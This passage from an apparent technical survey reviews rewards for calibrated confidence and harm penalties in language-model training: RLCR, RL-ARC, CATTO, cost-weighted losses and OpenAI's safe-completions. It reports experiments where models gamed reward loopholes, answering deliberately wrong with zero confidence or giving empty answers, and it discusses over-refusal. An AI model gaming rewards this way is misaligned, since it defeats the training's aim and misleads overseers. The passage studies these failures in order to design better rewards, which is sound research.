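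The squared form also means that RLCR gives less reward for progress on questions that the model nearly always gets wrong. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the right-or-wrong reward but less than 0.01 to RLCR's. Raising it from 90% to 95% adds 0.05 to the right-or-wrong reward and 0.09 to RLCR's.

### How large the weight can be

When the Brier term has weight λ, the expected reward for an answer with honestly reported confidence p is p − λp(1 − p). The table compares three weights, and its last column shows the logarithmic score.

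| Chance of being right | Brier, λ = 0.5 | Brier, λ = 1 | Brier, λ = 2 | Log score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.055 | 0.010 | −0.080 | −0.225 |
| 25% | 0.156 | 0.063 | −0.125 | −0.312 |
| 50% | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0 | −0.193 |
| 75% | 0.656 | 0.563 | 0.375 | 0.188 |
| 90% | 0.855 | 0.810 | 0.720 | 0.575 |

A model can always earn 0 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong, or no answer, with a confidence of 0. At λ = 2, that beats an honest attempt with a 25% chance of being right, which earns −0.125 on average. An honest attempt earns more than 0 only if its chance of being right is above 50%. For any λ above 1, the threshold is 1 − 1/λ, so at λ = 4 the model should attempt only questions it has more than a 75% chance of getting right. RLCR uses λ = 1, the largest weight at which any honest attempt with some chance of being right beats a deliberately wrong answer. Damani and colleagues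 state the same condition with the weight on correctness instead, requiring it to be at least 1.

They also tested a reward containing only the Brier term, starting from a model they had already trained to answer HotpotQA questions. When they applied this reward to the whole output, the model soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy and ECE were both zero. When they applied it only to the part of the output where the model discusses and states its confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08. Restricting the reward in this way prevented the collapse without any correctness term, although the full RLCR reward achieved a lower ECE of 0.03.

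No positive weight is entirely safe with the logarithmic score. An honestly reported answer then earns

p − λH(p), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

When p is small, H(p) is close to p(1 + log(1/p)), so the expected reward is about

p · [1 − λ(1 + log(1/p))]

As p shrinks, log(1/p) grows without limit, so the bracket eventually turns negative however small λ is. Below the value of p where this happens, a deliberately wrong answer scores better. The weight λ determines how often this matters. The threshold is about 65% with λ = 1, about 5% with λ = 0.25, and roughly one in 8,000 with λ = 0.1.

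Damani and colleagues built a small task to test whether training would lead a model to exploit this loophole. The model was given between zero and five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed it to answer −1, which is never right, with zero confidence. After training with the Brier version, the model predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly, with an ECE of 0.02. After training with the log score, it answered −1 almost every time and got nothing right.

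On HotpotQA the log score caused no such collapse. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version, and ECE was 0.07. Damani and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model. The prompt may matter too, because the small task's prompt described the loophole, while on HotpotQA the model would have had to discover it.

### What RLCR achieved

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and finally its confidence. A small extra reward encouraged it to follow this format. The model sampled 32 responses for each question.

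Damani and colleagues trained one version of the model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third, so that the model would face varying degrees of uncertainty. They trained the other version on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They tested each version on its own subject and on five or six unfamiliar sets of questions.

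They compared RLCR with a model trained only on the right-or-wrong reward, whose confidence was either stated by the model itself or estimated by another source. The strongest of these other sources was a classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model that reads the finished response and predicts whether it is right. Another, which took less compute, was a probe, a linear formula applied to the first model's internal activity. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

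| Method | HotpotQA | Six unfamiliar sets | Mathematics | Five unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7%, 0.53 | 53.3%, 0.40 | 56.1%, 0.39 | 47.8%, 0.45 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0%, 0.37 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 52.5%, 0.49 |
| with probe | 63.0%, 0.10 | 53.9%, 0.38 | 72.9%, 0.13 | 52.5%, 0.30 |
| with classifier (cross-entropy) | 63.0%, 0.07 | 53.9%, 0.24 | 72.9%, 0.10 | 52.5%, 0.33 |
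| with classifier (Brier) | 63.0%, 0.09 | 53.9%, 0.33 | 72.9%, 0.10 | 52.5%, 0.27 |
| RLCR | 62.1%, 0.03 | 56.2%, 0.21 | 72.7%, 0.10 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on the subject it trained on, although Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found a larger loss when they repeated the method. The right-or-wrong reward lowered ECE on the training subject, where accuracy had risen towards the model's high stated confidence, but raised ECE on unfamiliar questions. The HotpotQA version nearly always stated a confidence above 90%. When it stated 80% to 90% confidence on unfamiliar questions, its answers were right only about 30% of the time.

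RLCR's advantage over the classifiers is smaller when measured by AUROC than by ECE. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On HotpotQA it was 0.50 for the right-or-wrong model, 0.66 for the better classifier and 0.69 for RLCR. In mathematics, it was 0.67 for RLCR and 0.78 for both classifiers, even though all three had an ECE of 0.10. The classifiers were better at spotting which mathematics answers were wrong, but they required training and running a second large model.

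An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still a large error, and the results behind that average differed between question sets. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, every method was right about 90% of the time. The right-or-wrong model looked well calibrated there only because it stated 85% to 100% confidence in every answer. When the RLCR model answered the same unfamiliar question several times, its confidences in incompatible answers often added up to more than 100%.

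The written analysis accounts for only part of the gain in calibration. Without it, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, while the average response fell from 249 tokens to 113. Prompting the right-or-wrong model to write the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The model's analyses were vague in mathematics, so Damani and colleagues tried training it first on 500 analyses by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This improved calibration, but accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell to 43.8%. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a line to the prompt that warned it not to give numbers for non-mathematical questions brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

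RLCR also reduced calibration error in two other models, though by different amounts. On HotpotQA, replacing the right-or-wrong reward with RLCR lowered ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy dropped by less than a point for both models.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to questions with several plausible answers. For example, given a patient with a fever who coughs up blood, the model lists tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier score over the list. In a list of three, each answer's Brier score has a weight of one third, well below the limit of 1. On a set of medical cases, the model found more correct diagnoses than single-answer RLCR sampled three times, and used about a third as many tokens. However, its first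 diagnosis was right in only 43% of cases, compared with 55% for a single answer from RLCR.

### Confidence in the reasoning

A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and RLCR rewards it for being confident when it does. Lee and Lee ask the model for two numbers, its confidence a in the answer and its confidence s in the reasoning. Their method, RL-ARC, subtracts a further penalty from the RLCR reward:

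- 0.4 · (a − s)² if the answer is right
- 0.15 · s² if the answer is wrong

The penalty for right answers discourages the model from being highly confident in an answer when it doubts the reasoning behind it. The penalty for wrong answers discourages confidence in the reasoning that led to them. The reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning was sound, so s is in effect a second prediction of whether the answer will be right.

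With these penalties, a model also no longer maximizes its expected reward by reporting its confidence honestly. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the model gets the highest expected reward by stating 47% confidence in the answer and 34% in the reasoning. The distortion is small, since the optimal stated confidence in the answer is at most three points too low, and an answer that is more likely to be right still has a higher expected reward.

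Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics problems with GRPO, sampling eight responses per question. They tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems and six from other subjects. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE). The Llama model is a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

| Model and test | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
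| Qwen2.5-7B, other subjects | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B, other subjects | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-8B, mathematics | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Llama-8B, other subjects | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

In mathematics, RL-ARC's accuracy was within half a point of that of the right-or-wrong reward for both Qwen models, but it was lower for the Llama model (56.7% versus 59.5%).

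When Lee and Lee removed the penalty on right answers, Qwen2.5-7B's ECE on other subjects was 0.15, slightly better than with both penalties. When they removed the penalty on wrong answers instead, it was 0.21, about the same as RLCR's. The improvement in calibration thus came from the penalty on wrong answers, the simpler half of the method, which only lowers confidence after mistakes.

In another test, which is less favourable to the method, they shuffled Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidences at random among its answers. This kept the same set of numbers but removed any link between a number and its answer. On other subjects, ECE rose only from 0.16 to 0.19. Most of the improvement over the right-or-wrong reward's ECE of 0.50 therefore came from a better overall level of confidence, and little came from giving wrong answers lower confidence. The AUROC for these subjects, 0.54 for both RL-ARC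 and RLCR, is consistent with this.

### Targets from repeated sampling

A right-or-wrong outcome is a noisy training signal for confidence. When a model correctly gives an answer 70% confidence, the answer will still be wrong three times in ten, and in those cases a lower number would have received a higher reward. Jenane and colleagues replace the outcome with a target that they compute in two steps before training.

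They first sample several answers to each question and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. A separate program turns each answer into a list of numbers, such that answers with similar meanings get similar lists, and a matrix records the similarity of every pair. The measure of disagreement is the von Neumann entropy of that matrix,

S = −Σ μᵢ log μᵢ

where the μᵢ are the matrix's eigenvalues, scaled to add up to 1. If all the answers mean the same, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and S is zero. If N answers have nothing in common, every eigenvalue is 1/N and S reaches its maximum, log N.

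This score, S, ranks questions by uncertainty but is not a probability. The second step, Platt scaling, converts S into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−(A·S + B)). It chooses A and B so that the probabilities match how often the model was wrong on a separate set of questions.

During training, the model receives a question together with an answer that it gave earlier. It reflects on the answer in a sentence or two and states a probability u that the answer is wrong. If the target is t, the reward is

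1 − max(0.05, |u − t|)

With a target of 30%, stating 33% earns the maximum of 0.95, and stating 80% earns 0.50. Because the target t is a fixed probability, the unsquared distance is smallest when the model states t. If t were a 0-or-1 outcome, this distance would encourage exaggeration. The answers are fixed, so this training cannot make them worse, and the model cannot give a deliberately wrong answer. The new behaviour is stored in a small set of added parameters, which a user can switch on after the model has answered.

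Jenane and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18,000 general-knowledge questions and tested it on similar questions and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | ECE, general knowledge | AUROC | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.0% | 0.52 | 32.2% | 0.54 |
| Untrained, with reflection | 34.2% | 0.66 | 22.3% | 0.62 |
| Brier reward | 15.7% | 0.83 | 33.3% | 0.67 |
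| Entropy-based targets | 7.2% | 0.82 | 3.2% | 0.67 |

The entropy-based targets gave much better calibrated confidence scores than the Brier reward, but did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better. The comparison provides little evidence about RLCR itself, because the Brier-trained model also judged fixed answers and never learned to answer and state its confidence together. The evidence comes from one model and one unfamiliar set of questions.

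The targets are set per question, so different answers to the same question get the same target. If a model makes the same mistake every time, its samples all agree, and the target is high even though the answer is wrong. Platt scaling can correct the average level of these targets but cannot separate repeated mistakes from repeated correct answers.

### Calibration during preference training

Developers also train language models on preferences, given as pairs of responses in which one is better than the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measured against an earlier copy of the model. The loss depends only on this relative change, so the probabilities themselves can drift, and they often end up too high.

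Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, add a calibration loss for every token of both responses. Let c be the model's highest probability for any token at that position. In the better response, the target z for this confidence is

z = σ(probability of the response's token − highest probability of any other token)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The target is above one half when the model's first choice is the token in the response, and below it otherwise. In the worse response, the target is 1 − z, so that the model loses confidence where it would have written the same thing. The calibration loss is the average over tokens of

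z(1 − c) + (1 − z)c

and the combined objective is the DPO loss plus λ times the calibration losses of the two responses.

Parikh and colleagues chose this form partly because its gradient stays bounded when the targets are noisy, and partly because a loss of this kind, computed with the true outcomes, is never lower than the ECE. But for a fixed target the loss is linear in c, so it is lowest at one of the extremes, not at the target. It has the same form as the expected absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggerated forecasts. For an event with a 30% chance, changing the forecast from 30% to 0% lowers this loss but raises the ECE from 0 to 0.30.

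The loss nevertheless helped in their experiments. They trained Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice tasks, using right and wrong responses from DeepSeek-R1, and measured confidence on the token that names the chosen option. The in-domain columns show models trained and tested on the same dataset. The other columns show the model trained on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE, both in percent.

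| Dataset | DPO, in domain | With CATTO | DPO, trained on MMLU | With CATTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Bench 2 | 65.4, 19.4 | 64.1, 15.1 | 16.3, 40.6 | 16.8, 30.2 |
| SNLI | 75.4, 26.7 | 78.5, 19.1 | 39.1, 17.7 | 38.7, 16.2 |
| ANLI | 72.0, 24.7 | 72.5, 22.5 | 37.1, 23.3 | 37.0, 16.0 |
| TLDR | 63.9, 28.5 | 64.3, 26.0 | 27.7, 35.1 | 29.6, 31.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.4, 25.9 | 73.1, 23.3 | 40.4, 23.1 | 39.9, 17.6 |

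CATTO lowered ECE in all ten comparisons, and accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points. But its in-domain ECE was still 15% to 26%, which is far from calibrated. On ANLI, ordinary supervised training with label smoothing did better, with an ECE of 15.8% and an accuracy of 71.9%.

The results for models trained on MMLU are hard to interpret because these models all scored below random guessing on both Reward Bench 2 (25%, with four options) and TLDR (50%, with two). A lower ECE on these benchmarks may mostly reflect that a model that could not do the task was less confident.

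Parikh and colleagues also tried cross-entropy between the confidence and the same target, which does have its minimum at the target. Training with it gave an in-domain ECE 0.5 to 1.7 points higher than CATTO's on every dataset, possibly because the targets are not good estimates of the chance of being right. The formula keeps them between 27% and 73%, so a model that matched them exactly would be underconfident wherever it was nearly always right.

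CATTO's probabilities were also useful for choosing between answers. When the model sampled eight responses to each ANLI question and kept the one with the highest confidence, accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 68.5% for DPO alone.

### Use in deployed models

All of these experiments used openly available models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so they give little indication of how large the gains would be in a deployed frontier model (one of the most capable commercial systems). They also do not establish whether any developer has disclosed using a calibration reward in such a model. In 2025, Damani and colleagues wrote that almost all successful applications of reinforcement learning to reasoning used a right-or-wrong reward.

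## Penalising expected harm during training

A calibration penalty depends on how confident a model was when it made a mistake, but not on how much harm the mistake caused. In pneumonia screening, a false alarm inconveniences a healthy patient, while a missed case can be fatal. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) works through a case in which a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital with calibrated probabilities could account for this difference just by treating everyone whose risk exceeds 1/(1 + 99), or 1%.

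The argument for penalising expected harm during training is that a model with limited capacity or data cannot learn everything, and the harm from each kind of error affects what is most worth learning. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia and a small network can learn to recognise only one of two signs. The first sign divides the patients into equal halves with risks of 5% and 15%. The second identifies a tenth of the patients, none of whom has pneumonia, and leaves the rest with a risk of 11%. The first sign gives a lower average loss under ordinary cross-entropy, 0.311 against 0.314. But both halves are above the 1% threshold for treatment, so the hospital would still treat everyone. The second sign would spare one patient in ten a needless treatment, and it gives the lower loss, 2.84 against 2.95, when cross-entropy puts a weight of 99 on the pneumonia cases.

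Autor and colleagues call this reasoning the aligned learning premise. It is plausible, but training without the harm penalty and adjusting the predictions afterwards worked better in both applications they tested.

### A cost for each kind of error

The simplest harm term is a table that gives a cost to each combination of true class and chosen class. Developers often apply it by multiplying each example's loss by a weight for its class, or by showing the model the costly examples more often. With two classes, the weighted cross-entropy is

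loss = −w · y · log p − (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

where y is 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 if not, p is the reported probability, and w is 99 in this example.

This loss is not a proper scoring rule. For a patient with a true risk of q, its expected value is −99q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p). The slope with respect to p is zero where 99q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), so the best report is

p = 99q / (99q + 1 − q)

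For a true risk of 5%, that is 4.95/5.90, or 84%.

| True risk | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best report | 9% | 50% | 84% | 96% | 99% |

The weighting builds the treatment rule into the reported probability, so a report of 50% now means a true risk of 1%. Anyone who knows the weight can recover the true risk q from the report p with q = p/(p + 99(1 − p)), provided the model has learned to give the report that minimises the weighted loss. A doctor who does not know the weight will read 84% as meaning that the patient is very likely ill, although 19 out of 20 patients with that report are healthy.

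Developers may not know the costs when they train the model. Komisarenko (2026), in *Aligning Training Loss to Evaluation Metrics in Deep Learning*, replaces the single cost with a probability distribution over costs, which could come from expert opinion. Averaging over such a distribution can restore a proper scoring rule. Suppose a false alarm costs c, a miss costs 1 − c, the hospital treats whenever the predicted probability of disease, p, is above c, and c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A sick patient then goes untreated whenever c is above p, at an average cost of (1 − p)²/2, and a healthy patient gets treated whenever c is below p, at an average cost of p²/2. Both averages are half the Brier score, so training on the Brier score already penalises expected harm for developers who know nothing about the costs and treat every value of c as equally likely.

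Komisarenko compared 63 losses on image classification tasks, using 99 cost-sensitive measures. A loss built on nearly equal costs ranked in the top ten for 53% of the measures, more often than any other loss, even though some measures used very unequal costs. This gives some reason to doubt that the costs used in training must match those that apply later.

### Harm and calibration on the same output

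Developers can also leave cross-entropy unweighted and add harm as a separate penalty. Suppose the model's report p doubles as the probability that the hospital treats the patient, and an untreated case of pneumonia causes 10 units of harm. The expected harm for a patient with true risk q is 10 · q · (1 − p), and the expected combined objective is

−q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p) + 10 · q · (1 − p)

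In training, the patient's outcome takes the place of q, which nobody knows. Setting the slope to zero gives

(p − q) / (p(1 − p)) = 10q

For q = 5%, this becomes p² + p − 0.1 = 0, whose positive solution is 9.2%. The model predicts almost twice the true risk because a higher prediction leads to more treatment, and near the true risk the gain from extra treatment is larger than the loss from the less accurate prediction.

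A calibration penalty pulls the report back down. If the penalty is λ times the squared gap between p and q, a weight of 16 still leaves the report at 6%. If it is λ times the absolute gap, as in expected calibration error (ECE), a weight of 0.5 restores the report to the true 5%, but a patient with a true risk of 50% needs a weight of 5. A weight of 10 is enough for every patient, but then the harm term no longer affects any report, so tuning the weights in this set-up only decides which of the two terms prevails.

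The clash disappears if the model has one output for the probability and another for the action. Let a be the probability of recommending treatment, and return to costs of 99 and 1:

−y · log p − (1 − y) · log(1 − p) + λ · [99 · y · (1 − a) + (1 − y) · a]

Only the cross-entropy depends on p, so the best report is q. Only the bracket depends on a, and its expected value falls as a rises when 99q is greater than 1 − q, that is, when the risk is above 1%. For a patient with a 5% risk, the expected loss is therefore lowest when the model reports 5% and recommends treatment, at any positive λ. The two outputs usually share most of the network, so training for one may still leave less capacity for the other, but neither term in the loss rewards distorting the other term's output.

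Autor and colleagues make the same separation in their framework, where a prediction model produces the probability and a rule turns it into advice. If the best action depends only on the probability, such a rule can replace the second output.

### Charging for wrong answers

For a language model answering questions, the decision is often whether to answer at all. The right-or-wrong reward favours guessing over abstaining, as do the usual tests of language models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth may give partial credit.

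They propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence above which the model should answer. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only if p is greater than t, so answering beats abstaining exactly when the model's confidence exceeds t. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, 75% needs 3, and 90% needs 9. (The paper gives 2 for 75%, but by its own formula a penalty of 2 corresponds to 67%.) With a penalty of 9, an answer that is 80% likely to be right loses 1 point on average, while one 95% likely to be right gains 0.5.

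Several national exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers in this way. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold in the instructions for each question, as those exams do. Ideally the penalty would match the real harm of a wrong answer, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. A stated threshold allows objective grading even if it is arbitrary. It also lets one model be the best at every threshold, whereas with an unstated penalty a model that often abstains and one that rarely does will each score higher under some graders.

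Kalai and colleagues designed the scheme for testing, but it would also work as a reward, equal to the correctness reward minus a harm term of t/(1 − t) for each wrong answer. The threshold t would need to be chosen carefully. At t = 0.9, a model that is right 30% of the time and cannot yet tell which answers are right would lose 6 points per question on average if it answered, so its best policy is to always abstain. Under GRPO, a group of only abstentions has equal rewards, so the model would learn nothing from it.

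The penalty combines well with the Brier term that Damani and colleagues add to the reward, because the penalty affects whether the model answers, while the Brier term affects the confidence it states. With both terms and a penalty of 9, a model that answers and states its true confidence p has an expected reward of p² − 9(1 − p). Stating its true confidence still maximises the model's expected reward when it answers, and the threshold for answering rises only from 90% to 90.8%.

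### Learning the cost from comparisons

A fixed penalty for wrong answers makes sense when answers are either right or wrong, but a reply can be accurate in every detail and still help someone commit fraud. Developers therefore often take the harm score from a cost model.

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, set out the usual procedure. People see two replies to the same prompt and mark which is more harmful, separately from which is more helpful. The cost model gives each reply a cost c, and training adjusts these costs so that they predict the judgements under a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

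probability that people judge A more harmful than B = σ(c(A) − c(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

The prediction is 50% if the two costs are equal, 73% if they differ by 1, and 88% if they differ by 2. Training on the other set of judgements in the same way gives a reward model r for helpfulness. The language model then learns to maximise the average of r − λc, minus a further penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from its starting behaviour. Safe RLHF, the method that Du and colleagues build on, adjusts λ during training instead of fixing it.

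The cost model is an imperfect measure of expected harm because adding the same constant to every cost leaves all its predictions unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot show which replies are harmless, and a limit such as "the cost must stay below zero" has no meaning until something else fixes the zero, such as labels that mark single replies as safe or unsafe.

The more serious weakness is that a comparison records which reply is worse, but not how much worse. If 99% of people judge an insult more harmful than a greeting, and 99% judge instructions for a nerve agent more harmful than an insult, the fitted difference is 4.6 in both cases. Expected harm is probability times severity, but this procedure measures agreement between judges instead of severity.

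Even if the harm scores c are perfect, the penalty makes harmful replies less likely but doesn't rule them out. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^((r − λc)/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, raising a reply's harm score by 1 makes it about 22,000 times less likely relative to the others, but any reply the starting model could produce keeps some probability.

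### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI used a different formula when it trained GPT-5. Its earlier models learned to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows the weakness of this approach with two versions of a question about setting off pyrotechnic material from a distance. The earlier model o3 fully answered the neutrally worded version but refused the more suspicious one, although the same information would answer both.

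Their replacement, called safe-completions, grades the reply instead of the request. One reward model gives a safety score s between 0 and 1, where 1 means full compliance with OpenAI's content policy, 0 means a severe or definite violation, and values in between mean borderline or minor violations. Another gives a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1. A reply can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal clearly and offering useful alternatives. The reward is

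r = h · s

The table applies this rule to four invented replies to a risky request, alongside a weighted sum that subtracts λ(1 − s) from h.

| Reply | h | s | h · s | Sum, λ = 0.5 | Sum, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | −1.10 |
| Instructions with some details missing | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.65 | −0.10 |
| General safety guidance | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
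| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The product favours the general guidance without our having to choose a weight, while the sum does so only if λ is above 0.6. However, the product implicitly weights safety by h, because a small change in s changes the reward by h times as much. Safety therefore counts most for helpful replies and not at all for useless ones.

Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly adhering to the policy, but the formula still lets helpfulness offset violations. Suppose one style of reply has a helpfulness of 0.9 but is a severe violation one time in five. Its average reward is 0.72, higher than that of a style that is always safe and has a helpfulness of 0.7. The product also never falls below zero, so a violation can at most make the model lose the helpfulness reward it would have received.

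Yuan and colleagues tested the method in two comparisons. In a controlled experiment, they trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides safety training. The test set contained about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and another model graded four replies to each prompt.

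In the controlled experiment, safe-completions improved safety on ambiguous requests and left it about the same on harmless and openly malicious ones. Replies to malicious requests that were graded safe became more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale, because the model offered alternatives where the other version only refused. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit activity, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor. GPT-5 Thinking's rate of safe replies was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on ambiguous requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

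They also had people compare replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. Ties account for the missing share in the last column.

| Model | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

GPT-5 Thinking's remaining unsafe replies were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grading model rated 14.7% of them as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

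OpenAI ran these tests on its own method, but the controlled comparison and the outside reviewers make the results fairly convincing evidence that grading replies works better than grading requests. The results provide no evidence that a product is better than a weighted sum, because Yuan and colleagues did not test the same training with h − λ(1 − s) as the reward. Both versions of the safe-completions model were also first trained on example replies, which taught them to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer and a refusal with alternatives.

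### What harm is measured against

All of these terms score what happened, without asking what would have happened otherwise. In the example from Richens and colleagues of two treatments with equal survival, that was the only difference between them. Written as a formula, their definition of harm is

harm = average of max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

Benefit is defined like harm, but with the two utilities exchanged, so an action's expected utility is the default's expected utility plus benefit minus harm. For a model that maximises expected utility, one more unit of benefit offsets one more unit of harm. With the penalty λ, offsetting that harm takes 1 + λ units of benefit.

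Richens and colleagues use an assistant that manages an $80 investment to show how penalising harm differs from ordinary caution. The return averages $100, with a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies the investment by 20, which also multiplies any loss by 20. One that penalises variance never takes the guaranteed $10, whatever the penalty's weight, and cancels the investment once the weight is above 0.0032. The variance penalty counts the market's fluctuations as if the assistant had caused them. If the default is to leave the investment alone, an assistant that penalises harm never lowers the expected return.

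They also applied the definition to a dose-response model for the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, built from clinical trials, with no drug as the default. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. A lower dose reduced that effect by only 2% and the expected harm by 90%. The size of the reduction in harm depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses, which trials do not measure.

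Their strongest claim is a theorem about objectives that depend only on actions and outcomes. Under mild conditions, for any such objective, there is some change in the environment after which maximising it causes needless harm, even if the model is retrained in the new environment. Harm is needless if another action would have caused less harm with at least as much utility. The theorem does not show how likely such a change is.

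The measured harm depends heavily on the default action. Beckers and colleagues object in *Quantifying Harm* (2022) that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. If the only available treatment were the one that kills 20% of patients, the penalised utility would be 0.8 − 0.1λ with treatment and 0.5 without, so any λ above 3 would leave everyone untreated. Richens and colleagues set λ to 10 and 100 for the drug dose.

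Choosing standard medical practice as the default causes another problem, which Beckers and colleagues describe in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022). If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction, the action and the default are the same, so the harm is zero by definition. Beckers and colleagues instead compare outcomes with a default level of wellbeing, and consider every action that was available. If the default is being cured, the treatment that kills 20% of patients harms all of that 20%. The other treatment also leaves 20% dead, but 80% of those patients would have survived on the first treatment, assuming that the two treatments' effects are independent, so it harms 16% of patients.

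Richens and colleagues reply that this definition sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions and is infeasible to compute except in small models. Beckers and colleagues accept that the computation is hard in the worst case but expect most practical cases to be small enough for it to be feasible. They also accept that people will disagree about the right default.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025) raise a more recent objection, about consistency, in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*. They invent three options for patients with latent tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (full cure).

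| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for one sixth of patients, 4 for five sixths |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for one sixth |

Between half and two thirds of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and the same range do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever a change helps at least as many patients as it harms can therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. But at least two thirds of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment, so the same rule allows the doctor to switch back to no treatment. The average rank is 3.5 for all three options, so a doctor who compared averages would see no difference between them and have no reason to switch.

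This is a good objection to counting harmed patients and resetting the default after each switch. It does not apply to Richens and colleagues' penalised utility with a fixed default, because that utility gives each option a single number, and ranking options by a single number cannot produce a cycle.

Sarvet and Stensrud's other point, that a trial can only set bounds on this kind of harm, is harder to answer. Nobody sees the same patient both treated and untreated. If half of patients die untreated and 20% die when treated, the share who die because of the treatment could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. Both treatments in the original example have these death rates, so no trial of survival alone could show that one has a harm of zero and the other 0.1. In *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) add that if the outcome is death, a policy chosen to limit counterfactual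 harm will in general lead to more deaths than one chosen by expected outcomes. This happens in the example when λ is above 3.

The same question about the default arises less formally for language models. The test in OpenAI's revised policy on illicit behaviour is whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, and the policy allows broad overviews of methods that are common knowledge. This is close to comparing the reply with what the user could have done without the model.

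### Rare disasters in an average

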